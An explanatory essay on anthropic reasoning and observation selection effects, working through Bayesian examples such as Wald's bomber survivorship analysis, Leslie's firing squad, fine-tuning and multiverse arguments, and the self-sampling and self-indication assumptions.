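# Anthropic reasoning and observation selection: why situations that cannot occur are not observed

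## What does it mean that a situation which cannot occur is not observed?

Anthropic reasoning treats one's own existence, or one's place among observers, as evidence about the world. It grew out of cosmology in the 1970s, and philosophers and scientists have since applied it to the risk of human extinction, the frequency of intelligent life and the number of people who will ever live. It is part of the study of observation selection effects, which are skews in the evidence that arise because observers could have seen only some of the possible cases. A telephone pollster, for instance, hears only from people who have a telephone.

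Anthropic reasoning rests on the fact that nobody observes a situation that cannot occur. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but people make mistakes with similar statements. They treat never having seen something as a sign that it cannot occur, or seeing it often as a sign that it occurs easily. These inferences are sometimes sound, and a little probability theory is enough to show when.

### Evidence and conditioning

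A hypothesis is a claim that may be true or false, and evidence is anything one learns that bears on it. Conditioning means revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of something one takes as known. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in (the prior), and P(H | E) for its probability afterwards. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

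where P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable it is overall, averaged over H and its rivals.

Suppose that bag A holds eight red balls and two white ones, and bag B holds four red and six white. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and draws a red ball from it. The prior probability of bag A is 0.5. The probability of drawing a red ball is 0.8 from bag A and 0.4 from bag B, or 0.6 overall, so the probability of bag A rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or two thirds. The likelihood ratio gives the same result more quickly. It is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, here 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so even odds become 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds.

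The odds depend on the prior, which is easy to forget. If bag A had started with only one chance in four, the same red ball would have raised its odds from 1:3 to 2:3, and bag B would still be more likely. The astronomer Arthur Eddington (1939) left the prior out of a similar example in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in a review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, that Eddington's odds of 2:1 required an unstated premise, that the two bags were equally likely to begin with.

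If evidence is equally probable under two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them, however striking it looks.

### The fishing net

Eddington's book also contains a well-known illustration of how the method of observation affects what is found. A zoologist who studies fish casts a net into the ocean and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which pass through the net. The zoologist replies that anything the net cannot catch is outside the science of fish. A more tactful onlooker then suggests that one could learn something by examining the net.

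The net is an example of a selection rule, the process that determines which cases are observed. A selection rule affects the likelihood ratio between hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the sea holds no creatures under two inches, and another is that half its creatures are that small. If a net that catches all sizes equally well brings up three creatures, all of them larger, this catch has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. The likelihood ratio is 8, so even odds become 8 to 1 in favor of the first. If the net has a two-inch mesh, the catch is certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1, and three thousand more creatures from the same net would not change it.

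Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* uses the example of a hundred fish caught from a pond, all over six inches long. The catch is no evidence about small fish if the net cannot hold them. If the net sampled at random, the same catch would be good evidence that small fish are rare or absent, because even if only one fish in twenty were small, a random hundred would include none of them only about six times in a thousand.

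A selection rule undermines only generalisations about the property it sorts by, or about something correlated with that property. The mesh therefore doesn't undermine the ichthyologist's claim about gills, unless creatures without gills also tend to be small. Broad gives the claim about length its proper form, as a law about every "fish that I can catch". This law has no exceptions, because it can be deduced from the mesh without looking at the catch. But it covers only catches, so it leaves open what else is in the sea.

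Eddington wanted the analogy to support a much stronger claim. He believed that physicists could derive all the fundamental laws of nature, and numbers such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, from the sensory and intellectual equipment with which they observe. Broad allowed that readers might find this "a large order". The fishing net analogy doesn't support the claim, because the size of the mesh explains little more than why fish in a certain range of lengths are missing from the catch.

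### The returning aircraft

Most selection rules make some cases rarer without removing them all. The standard example is the mathematician Abraham Wald's work on damaged bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War, which he did at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. In the popular version, which Anders Sandberg repeats in *Observer selection effects*, Wald advised the military to put armour where the returning planes showed no damage. Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald saw why hits there might be less dangerous.

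In the wartime memoranda reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) demonstrates his method on an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The other 41 do not return, so nobody can inspect them.

Wald assumes that hits account for all the losses and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, whatever hits it has already taken. The planes that came back with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, so dividing 29 by q² restores the original number. The same goes for the other groups, and the restored groups must add up to the 160 planes that did not come back untouched:

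68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

Solving for q gives about 0.85. We can therefore estimate how dangerous a hit is from the survivors and a count of the missing.

To find the weak parts of the plane, Wald assumes that bullets hit each part in proportion to its area, then compares each part's share of the area with its share of the holes in the planes that returned.

| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Probability of surviving a hit |
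|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 0.98 |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' theorem. For the engines, the probability of surviving a hit is the share of survived hits that fell on the engines, times the overall probability of surviving a hit, divided by the share of all hits that fall on the engines: 0.193 × 0.85 / 0.269 = 0.61. A hit on the engines is about eight times as likely to bring the plane down as a hit on the fuselage, but a mechanic who counted holes would have found 78 in the fuselage and 39 in the engines, and might have concluded that the fuselage was more vulnerable.

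All this depends on how hits fall on planes in general, which we cannot learn from the returning planes alone. Wald shows why with a plane divided into two areas, where every hit on the returning planes lies in one of them. Bullets may never strike the other area, or they may strike it and bring down the plane every time. The record of damage would be the same either way. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the sample, and Wald suggests using the known dispersion of the guns or firing dummy bullets and recording where they land.

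### Four reasons for an absence

An area without holes is a small example of a general problem. A situation can go unobserved for quite different reasons, which call for different responses.

The situation may be impossible under current conditions. If the enemy's guns cannot reach some part of the plane, no plane has a hole there, whether or not it returned, so the absence of such holes in the sample reflects their absence in all the planes. A new gun or a different angle of attack could change those conditions and make the hit possible.

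A situation may also go unobserved because it occurred but did not last. Small, old impact craters are scarce on Earth because erosion has worn them away. Sandberg also mentions hedge funds: if firms quietly remove the funds that do badly, those left to advertise will all have beaten the market. Somebody looking at the right moment could have seen the lost craters and the failed funds. A count of what remains depends on both how often a thing arises and how long it lasts, and we cannot separate the two from the count alone.

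Other situations persist but are not sampled, like the small fish that slip through a net and could be caught with a finer one. *Anthropic Bias*, a review of Bostrom's book of that title in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of the *Literary Digest* poll for the 1936 American presidential election, which relied heavily on lists of people with telephones and was biased against supporters of Roosevelt. A better list of names would have reached those voters.

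Other situations do occur but leave no observer. A disaster that makes a planet uninhabitable may leave a great deal of physical debris, but nobody on that planet will ever study it, and better instruments would not change that. Philosophers often illustrate this with a prisoner who survives a firing squad and who would not be there to wonder about the outcome if the shots had been fatal.

The right description can depend on the observer. To the mechanic in the hangar, a lost bomber is a case that did not last, and the mechanic would be there whether or not it returned. The crew, however, could inspect the damage only if the plane survived.

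### What the truism is good for

A situation can be observed only if it occurs, so one that cannot occur is never observed. This is true in every world we might inhabit, so it cannot by itself favour one account of the world over another. The converse, that whatever is not observed cannot occur, is false, because the small fish exist even though they are not observed.

The truism that impossible situations are not observed is useful as one term of a likelihood ratio. Suppose someone has never seen a certain kind of situation and wonders whether it can occur. If it cannot, the probability of never having seen it is 1. If it can, that probability is 1 − d, where d is the probability that it would have occurred, lasted and entered the sample. The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is therefore 1/(1 − d).

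Suppose that a situation of this kind, if possible, would have occurred with probability 0.8, would have lasted with probability 0.9 if it occurred, and would then have entered the sample with probability 0.9. That makes d about 0.65 and the ratio about 2.8, so someone who began at even odds should now think impossibility about 74% likely. If only one such situation in twenty lasted long enough for anyone to find it, d would fall to 0.036, the ratio to 1.04, and the probability of impossibility to about 51%, even though the observer saw no such situation in either case. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the ratio is exactly 1 and the absence is uninformative. Estimates of these probabilities have to come largely from knowledge of the net, the guns or the weather, for the reason Wald gave.

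Situations that leave no observer are harder to fit into this calculation. Someone who would not be here if a disaster had happened could not have recorded it. If they take their own presence as known, the absence of the disaster is certain under either hypothesis, so they learn nothing from it. If they instead count their presence as evidence, they need a rule for doing so, and the two main candidates, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), can give different answers.

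### Where the vocabulary comes from

The physicist Brandon Carter brought the word "anthropic" into the discussion. His weak anthropic principle of 1974 holds that what we can expect to observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. To use an example from Marc Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025), nobody should expect to look around and find an atmosphere at 10,000 kelvin.

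Burock reports a long dispute over whether the anthropic principle is vacuous or a modest but essential constraint on cosmology. The disagreement is smaller than the literature suggests. Taken alone, the principle is as empty as the truism that impossible situations are not observed, but combined with a fact about what observers need, it can limit what we should expect to observe. The physicist Robert Dicke argued this way in 1961. He reasoned that living observers could not find the universe at a tenth of its present age, because stars would not yet have made enough carbon, so the age they observe is not a random draw from all possible ages.

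Writers have used the terms inconsistently ever since. Some reference works treat "anthropic principle" and "observation selection effect" as synonyms. Sandberg counts hedge funds and slow queues among observation selection effects, although nobody's existence depends on either. LessWrong's *Observation Selection Effect*, an entry in an online forum's wiki, reserves the term for cases where some property of a thing is correlated with the observer's existence, and adds that the study of such cases is sometimes called anthropic reasoning. Bostrom, in his chapter *Anthropic Principles*, surveys the attempts to state the idea as a principle and judges that none quite succeeds.

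It is clearer to distinguish observation selection effects from anthropic reasoning. An observation selection effect, in the broad sense that includes those from fishing nets and polls, is a feature of the evidence, and ordinary conditioning accounts for it once one knows the selection rule. In anthropic reasoning, one also treats one's own existence or position as evidence.

An example from Burock shows how the way an observation is selected affects what we can infer from it. Suppose a forest holds either a pack of five wolves or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and a guide is sure to show you a wolf in either case. Seeing the wolf leaves the odds even. If instead both packs live in the forest and you glimpse one wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the pack of ten. Burock also argues that reasoning about observers needs no special method. Many writers on the subject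 would disagree, but the wolf calculations hold either way.

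## What does a surviving case show about the cases that failed?

As with the wolves in the forest, what survivors show depends on how we came to see them. A species that came through an ice age may show that ice ages are not very dangerous to species of its kind. But if it is one of a lucky few, it shows little about the danger, since anyone who looks for living species will find a survivor.

### Two ways of treating survival

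Write S for the statement that some case survived, and H for a hypothesis about how dangerous its situation was. Someone who counts survival as evidence applies Bayes' theorem to it:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

Hypotheses on which survival was likely gain by this, and the others lose. Someone who takes survival as given starts from a probability that already assumes it, and revises that probability only in the light of further evidence E:

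P(H | E, S) = P(E | H, S) × P(H | S) / P(E | S)

Here P(S | H), the probability of surviving given H, no longer appears. If E is only the fact that the case survived, then P(E | H, S) is 1 for every hypothesis H, so the odds do not change.

The following figures are an illustration and describe no real organisms. A thousand lineages, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants, face the same danger. On one hypothesis the danger is mild and 90% of lineages survive. On the other it is severe and 1% survive. The two hypotheses start out equally likely. A biologist picks one of the thousand original lineages at random and finds it alive. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90 to 1, so the probability that the danger was mild rises from 50% to about 99%. A second biologist picks from a list of living lineages. Hers was bound to be alive, whether the list has about 900 names or about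 ten, so her ratio is 1 to 1 and she should still think the two hypotheses equally likely. (If she knew that a thousand lineages had started, she could learn a great deal by counting the names.)

The second biologist can also learn from other evidence. Suppose that 20% of the lineages that survive a mild danger carry genetic signs of having once shrunk to a handful of individuals, compared with 60% of those that survive a severe one. If her lineage carries these signs, this evidence favours a severe danger by 3 to 1, and the probability of a mild one falls to 25%. The first biologist would apply the same ratio to odds of 90 to 1 in favour of a mild danger, which would fall to 30 to 1.

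Both formulas are theorems of probability, and nobody in the disputes that follow rejects either. The difficulty is what value to give P(H | S), which the second formula assumes. The first biologist has to get it from the first formula, which brings back the 90 to 1. The second biologist may set it equal to P(H), because her way of choosing guaranteed her a living lineage. So survival is uninformative only if something guaranteed it, not merely because a formula takes it as given.

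A list of survivors could have been empty, so finding any name on it can be evidence about how severe the danger was. With a thousand lineages this evidence is negligible, since even a severe danger would almost certainly leave a few survivors. But if only ten lineages had faced the danger, the chance that at least one survived would be about 0.096 if the danger was severe and practically 1 if it was mild. Finding any survivor would then favour a mild danger by about 10 to 1. With a single lineage, the ratio would be 90 to 1.

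Now suppose the person asking belongs to a surviving lineage. She did not pick it at random from the original thousand, nor did she pick it from a list. If it had died out, she would never have existed. Philosophers have argued about which of the two biologists she resembles, mostly using an example about an execution.

### The firing squad

In an example from John Leslie's book *Universes* (1989), fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner might remark that if they had not all missed, he would not be there to think about it. Leslie accepts this but thinks the prisoner should still want to know why they missed, and that he has good reason to suspect they meant to.

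Suppose that before the shots the prisoner thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the marksmen have secretly agreed to miss, and that a marksman who aims to kill misses one time in ten. The chance that all fifty miss by accident is then 1 in 10⁵⁰. If the prisoner treats his survival as evidence, the odds of an agreement go from a million to one against to about 10⁴⁴ to one in favour. If he takes his survival as given, the chance of an agreement stays at one in a million.

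Leslie had cosmology in mind. Several features of the universe appear to be fine-tuned, meaning that life could not have arisen if they had been slightly different. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom gives the example of the early universe's expansion. If it had been slightly faster, no galaxies would have formed, and if it had been slightly slower, the universe would soon have collapsed. Some people infer a designer from this, and others infer that there are very many universes with different features. Both groups compare us to the prisoner.

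In *The Design Argument*, an essay from the early 2000s, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued against inferring a designer from the constants of nature. We could not have observed constants that rule out our own existence. Sober argued that once we take our existence as given, the probability of observing suitable constants is 1 whether a designer or chance set them, just as a net with a two-inch mesh catches only large fish whatever the sea contains. He applied the same reasoning to the prisoner, who could not have observed anything except survival and so cannot treat it as evidence of an agreement, though a bystander can.

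It is hard to accept Sober's view that the prisoner cannot treat his own survival as evidence that the marksmen missed on purpose. The bystander is an outside observer, someone whose existence does not depend on the outcome, but she and the prisoner can share everything they know. If he asks her afterwards whether the marksmen missed on purpose, she will say that they almost certainly did, and on Sober's view he would have to answer that her reasoning is sound but that he cannot use it. The prisoner could also have decided in advance that, if he was still alive in a minute, he would conclude that the marksmen had agreed to miss, and nothing that happens in that minute gives him a reason to change his mind.

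In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg replied to Sober that firing squad cases involve no observation selection effect. He traced the mistake to the choice of background information and applied the same diagnosis to the design argument. Two statements are easy to confuse. The first is that if the prisoner observes the outcome, he will observe that he survived. That was true before anyone fired and would have been true had he died, and adding it to the background does not change the probability that he survived. The second is that he does observe the outcome. This entails that he survived, so adding it to the background assumes the fact he wants to reason from.

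The prisoner's survival is like a full fishing net. The mesh ensures that any fish in the net is large, but not that the net catches anything. A full net is therefore some evidence that the sea holds large fish, because the net would have come up empty in a sea without them.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober now allowed that the prisoner may count his survival as evidence, but held that this does not help the argument from fine-tuning. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he can start from that fact and ask how probable it was that he would survive them. We have no such starting point, because nobody was alive before the constants of nature had their values.

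Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson made a similar distinction in 1998, in reply to Peter van Inwagen's version of the story. In it, you must draw a straw from a bundle of 1,048,576 and will die instantly unless you draw the shortest. You draw the shortest, and van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that somebody rigged the draw. Carlson and Olsson objected that you could have thought about this outcome beforehand, whereas nobody could have specified in advance that a universe would suit life. Bostrom tests the objection by changing the story. In an otherwise lifeless universe, a simple machine draws the straw, and a woman who has been unconscious since the beginning of time will wake only if it draws the shortest. She wakes and learns how the machine works. It seems to Bostrom that she too should find the result surprising, although he admits the case is less clear than the original.

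In this variant the woman has no earlier standpoint, but she can still work out that a fair draw had about one chance in a million of waking anybody. She can do this because she has a description of the set-up that includes her waking as one possibility among many and gives each a probability. If that is enough, Sober's appeal to what the prisoner knew beforehand is irrelevant. But she can get the description by examining the machine, and we have nothing like it for the constants of nature, whose range of possible values and their probabilities are conjectures. Sober's conclusion about fine-tuning may therefore be more secure than the reason he gives for it.

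Carlson and Olsson also pointed out that whether you should infer rigging depends on whether it was feasible. If you drew the shortest straw because you had drunk exactly two pints of Guinness the night before, you would hardly suppose that a benefactor had arranged for you to drink them. Bostrom agrees, but attributes this to the low prior probability of rigging, because nobody could have foreseen so delicate a chain of causes. Even when survival is far more likely under one hypothesis than another, that hypothesis can remain improbable.

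### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The designer hypothesis concerns a single attempt, which somebody may have steered. The rival explanation, that there are many universes, concerns the number of attempts. Ian Hacking raised a further objection to this explanation in *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (1987). A gambler walks into a room just as someone rolls a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls already that evening. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think that past rolls affect the next one. This gambler makes the inverse mistake of inferring earlier rolls from the one he saw. That roll had one chance in 36 of being a double six however many came before it, so the likelihood ratio between a long evening of rolls and a short one is 1.

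Hacking thought some cosmologists made the same mistake. The physicist John Wheeler had suggested that the universe expands, collapses and begins again without end, with new constants each time. Hacking argued that a present universe suited to life is no reason to believe in earlier ones that were not.

Leslie and two other philosophers replied separately in 1988 that Hacking's story lacks a selection effect, because the gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was. Suppose instead that he waits outside and someone calls him in only when a double six comes up. His chance of being called in is 1/36, or about 0.03, if there is one roll that evening, and about 0.94 if there are a hundred. Being called in therefore favours a hundred rolls over one by about 34 to 1, and his reasoning is no longer fallacious.

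White (2000), in *Fine-tuning and multiple universes*, put the objection in a form that this reply does not obviously meet. Hacking had objected only to Wheeler's sequence of universes, but as *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* points out, White's version applies to every kind of multiverse. Like Hacking, White relies on the rule that one should reason from the most specific thing one knows. In Hacking's example, a strong swimmer drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is crossing the Gulf of Mexico. The hurricane would be an excellent explanation of the vaguer fact that he drowned in either the lake or the Gulf, but nobody who knows he drowned in the lake should blame the hurricane.

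White's argument is short enough to set out in full. Call our universe α. Suppose that a universe can have any of n settings, all equally probable, and that only one of them permits life. Let M be the hypothesis that there are many universes. The vaguer fact is that some universe permits life, and M makes this more probable. If n is 1,000, the probability is 0.001 with one universe and about 0.993 with 5,000. But we know the more specific fact that α permits life, and for this

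P(α permits life | M) = P(α permits life | not M) = 1/n

because each universe gets its setting independently, like separate rolls of a die. The ratio is 1, so what we know gives no support to M.

Bostrom's main reply appeals to symmetry. White agrees that learning only that some universe permits life would support M. The probability of M at that point must be an average of its probabilities given each possible answer to which universe it is. So if learning that it is α removes the support, learning that it is some other universe would have to increase the support. Bostrom sees no reason why α should count against M when any other universe would have counted for it.

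White could answer by assuming that α exists on both hypotheses and that the other universes exist only if M is true. Learning that one of the others permits life would then show that it exists, and so prove M, which means we should expect the asymmetry. A supporter of the multiverse should question that assumption. We can pick out α only because we live in it, and we live in it only because it permits life, so we did not identify α first and learn afterwards that it was habitable.

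Bostrom also disputes the claim that universes are independent. In cosmological theories where universes form as bubbles in a common background, the features of one are evidence about the process that produced the others. This weakens White's premise as a general claim, but it does not show that a habitable universe favours many universes over few, since the correlation could favour either. Seward (2013), in *Fine-tuning as Evidence for a Multiverse*, also holds that White's point applies at most to a limited set of multiverses, and adds that one can make design hypotheses sensitive or insensitive to fine-tuning in the same way.

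A thought experiment in Coleman's *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) helps show where the two sides disagree. A woman finds herself in a room marked with the year of her birth, and she knows that people survive only in rooms that match their birth year. Either every room in the building has this number, or the numbers vary. Before taking her observation into account, Coleman considers it 10,000 times less probable that every room has her year than that the numbers vary. He then gives her observation a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, since a survivor can find herself only in a matching room. The likelihoods cancel, so his conclusion of 10,000 to 1 in favour of varied numbers comes entirely from the priors.

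White could accept Coleman's priors and still reject his conclusion. If the woman was already assigned to this room, then in the building with varied numbers she had only one chance in 10,000 of surviving. That cancels the prior odds and makes the hypotheses equally probable. Coleman gets the same result for a version in which people survive whatever the number on the room. White and Coleman would therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the evidence is that this woman survived or that there was a survivor to ask the question.

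### The rate of success and the number of attempts

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, takes the central question to be how the universe with life came to be selected for observation, and concludes that the argument for many universes survives once we account for that selection. Bostrom develops the same idea in a parable. You are an angel, and God has gone away to create either one universe or many. You think the two are equally likely. A messenger returns and reports that universe α exists.

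If the messenger set out to find any universe at all, you learn nothing from his report about how many there are, because he was bound to find one. If he had first picked α from all the possible universes and then checked whether God had made it, his success would suggest that God had made a great many. Neither case matches ours, because we did not pick α from a list of possibilities and we could not have reported on a universe without observers. Bostrom therefore has the messenger look for a universe that contains observers. If God had made sure that at least one universe would contain them, the report is again uninformative. But if each universe had only a small chance of containing observers, the report is evidence for many universes, because with only one the messenger would probably have found nothing to report.

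Such a report would favour 5,000 universes over one by 993 to 1, using the figures given above for White's argument. It would hardly favour five million over 5,000, since with 5,000 the messenger is already almost certain to succeed. Bostrom holds that fine-tuning supports theories on which at least one universe with observers was likely, but that this support does not keep growing with the number of universes. A bigger multiverse is more likely to contain α, but the messenger is then less likely to pick α from the rest, and the two effects balance.

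The lineages show why the same selection rule can weaken one inference and strengthen another. The table gives the probability of each kind of evidence for different survival rates and numbers of lineages.

| Hypothesis | A lineage chosen in advance is alive | At least one lineage is alive |
|---|---|---|
| One lineage, 90% survive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One lineage, 1% survive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A thousand lineages, 90% survive | 0.9 | almost 1 |
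| A thousand lineages, 1% survive | 0.01 | 0.99996 |

If we chose the lineage in advance, finding it alive is evidence about the survival rate but not about the number of lineages. This part of Hacking's objection is correct. If we could only have been shown a survivor, we learn only that at least one lineage survived. That is evidence against a low survival rate combined with few lineages, but we can't use it to distinguish a high rate from a low rate with many lineages.

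The number of other lineages therefore matters to a member of a surviving lineage. If hers was the only one, the two columns agree and she has good evidence that the danger was mild. If there were a thousand, the columns disagree. Suppose that before the danger, someone in every lineage left a note for later generations: "If you are alive to read this, the danger was probably mild." Each writer reasoned correctly about their own lineage. But some lineages survive to read the note in either case, about 900 if the danger was mild and about ten if it was severe. Whether a reader should take that difference into account depends on how one reasons about being one observer among others, and the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions give different rules for this.

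### Removing surprise and giving an explanation

Much of this literature asks whether survival, or a habitable universe, is surprising. Improbability alone does not make something surprising. Any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is as improbable as a hundred heads, but only a few sequences would make us suspect the coin. Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an event is surprising when it seems nearly impossible given what we believed about the circumstances, makes us doubt those beliefs, and would be highly probable under some alternative that is unlikely but not absurd. For a hundred heads, one such alternative is that the coin has two heads.

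George Schlesinger objected to Horwich's account with the example of a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, the only buildings one man owned. This is surprising even though we can think of no better explanation. Bostrom objects that anyone with the probabilities Horwich's account requires can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how well the evidence supports the alternative, without also deciding whether the event is surprising.

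Pointing to a selection effect can remove surprise, which is easy to mistake for an explanation. In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2025) say they think Carter's principle is unclear because physical theories do not define an observer. They replace "our presence as observers" with a physical condition that a theory can describe and from which observers might arise, such as small density variations in the early universe. The revised principle can predict what we should expect to measure, but they do not claim that it explains the measured value in the way physical theories usually do. They hold that it "explains away our surprise", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher John Earman.

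Physicists usually reason forward from the constants to the stars, whereas reasoning from a selection effect works back from a later condition to what the constants must have been. Azhar and Linnemann note that this reverses the standard direction of explanation, even if one doubts that all explanations in physics are causal. They do not propose it as a replacement for standard explanations, and they allow that a constant's value explained this way may also have a causal explanation that nobody has found yet.

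The Earth's distance from the Sun is a simpler case. We could not have arisen on a planet much hotter or colder than ours, and there are many planets, so it is not surprising that we live on a temperate one. But this does not explain how the Earth came to have its orbit. That requires an account of how planets form, which would be the same if nobody lived here.

It matters in this example that we already know of many other planets. According to Bostrom, Earman accepted such reasoning as a way to relieve puzzlement about the universe only if we have substantial independent reasons to believe in the many universes it requires. Bostrom agrees that the puzzle remains without the other universes, but he rejects the claim that the prospect of solving it gives us no reason to believe in them. As in the dispute with White, the question is whether fine-tuning raises the probability of a multiverse.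 If it does, it provides part of the support that Earman wanted from elsewhere.

Even if the prisoner is no longer surprised that he survived, he has a practical reason to want an explanation. If he must face the same fifty marksmen again tomorrow, he will live if they missed on purpose and have not changed their minds, but he will almost certainly die if they missed by accident. His remark that he could only have observed his own survival is true in both cases, so it does not help him predict whether he will live.

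## What does reasoning about observers add?

A woman who finds one of the notes written before the danger knows that her own lineage survived. This implies that some lineage survived, which is a fact about the world that anyone could state, but it also includes information about who she is, which philosophers call indexical information. Bayes' theorem does not determine how probable it was that she would be one of the survivors, so she needs a further rule to assign that probability.

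### Three rules

A possible world is a complete description of how things might have turned out. P(w) is the prior probability of a world w, n is the number of observers in it, and k is the number of those observers who have exactly your evidence.

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, states the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, the set of observers from which one counts oneself as drawn. If n counts the members of that class, the chance of having your evidence in world w is k/n, so

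weight of w under SSA = P(w) × k/n

The probability of a hypothesis is the total weight of the worlds where it is true divided by the total weight of all worlds. A world without observers gets no weight.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number. In calculations it usually comes together with random sampling, and LessWrong notes that people sometimes use "SIA" as shorthand for the pair. Multiplying by n cancels the n in the fraction:

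weight of w under SIA = P(w) × k

The size of the reference class no longer appears in the calculation, so it doesn't matter who else the class includes, as long as it includes everyone who could have had your evidence.

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed to do without both assumptions. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) you condition on everything you know, down to the most trivial memory, but leave out any "I" or "now". Your evidence is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your memories:

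P(H | memories) = P(someone has these memories | H) × P(H) / P(someone has these memories)

Neal uses an imaginary experiment to show why the trivial memories matter. You are one of its subjects, and you think any number of subjects from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each subject, alone in a room, tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject falls from 0.05 to 0.009, and the probability that there are 20 rises to 0.069. That seems wrong, because you were bound to get some sequence and this one has nothing to do with the number of subjects.

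If you also include your age, your old school and your opinion of rice pudding, the chance that any one recruit has all these characteristics and tosses that sequence is some tiny number ε. The chance that one of n recruits does is then almost exactly nε. The sequence no longer makes a difference, and the probability of n subjects becomes n/210, which is 0.005 for one subject and 0.095 for twenty. The only remaining evidence is that the experimenters recruited you, which was more likely if they needed more people.

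### The observation equation

Bostrom's own theory goes into finer detail. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he applies self-sampling to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. This allows for uncertainty about when one is as well as who one is. His observation equation is

Pα(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ Pα(wσ) / |Oσ ∩ O(wσ)|, summed over every σ in Oh ∩ Oe

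α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, Pα stands for its degrees of belief, h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. Oh and Oe are the sets of possible observer-moments of which h and e, respectively, are true. The sum runs over every possible observer-moment σ that has the evidence and is in a world where the hypothesis holds. wσ is σ's world, O(wσ) is the set of all observer-moments in that world, and Oσ is σ's reference class. The vertical bars count members, so the denominator is the number of observer-moments in σ's world that belong to σ's reference class. γ is the same sum taken over all of Oe, whether or not h is true, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

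The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) interprets each term in the sum as the prior probability of being a particular observer-moment, which is the probability of its world split equally among the members of its reference class in that world. The equation is then the usual formula for conditional probability. If k of the n members in a world w have the evidence, their terms add up to P(w) × k/n, which is the SSA weight.

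Bostrom applies the equation to a thought experiment in which a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded person. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with a light and a mirror. If each hour of a person's experience counts as one observer-moment, heads produces four and tails produces two.

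Suppose the light is on and you see a black beard. If all observer-moments share one reference class, the term for heads is 0.5/4 = 0.125 and the term for tails is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the probability of heads is one third. If people who know that they have a black beard form their own class, both denominators are 1 and the probability of heads is one half. Bostrom counts it as a virtue that the equation allows either class, since he sees no solid grounds for thinking only one choice is rational.

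### One lineage and a million

The example of the lineages shows how much the rules can differ. As before, 90% of lineages survive a mild danger and 1% survive a severe one, and the two dangers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose only descendants who live after the danger can reason about it, every surviving lineage has the same number of these descendants, and together they make up the reference class.

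If there is only one lineage, the probability that the danger is mild and the lineage survives is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the danger is severe and the lineage survives is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. All other worlds are empty. SSA excludes the empty worlds, so the odds are 0.45 to 0.005, or 90 to 1, in favour of a mild danger. SIA multiplies both probabilities by the same number of descendants, so it gives the same odds.

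With a million lineages, about 900,000 survive a mild danger and about 10,000 survive a severe one. The chance that a severe danger kills them all is 0.99 to the millionth power, which is practically zero, so there are almost no empty worlds to discard under SSA. Whichever hypothesis is true, everyone in the reference class belongs to a surviving lineage, so k/n is 1 and the ratio is about 1 to 1. Under SIA, each hypothesis is weighted by its number of survivors, so the ratio is 900,000 to 10,000, or again 90 to 1.

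SSA in effect puts the reader in the position of the biologist who picked from a list of living lineages, while SIA puts her in the position of the one who picked from the original lineages before knowing which had survived.

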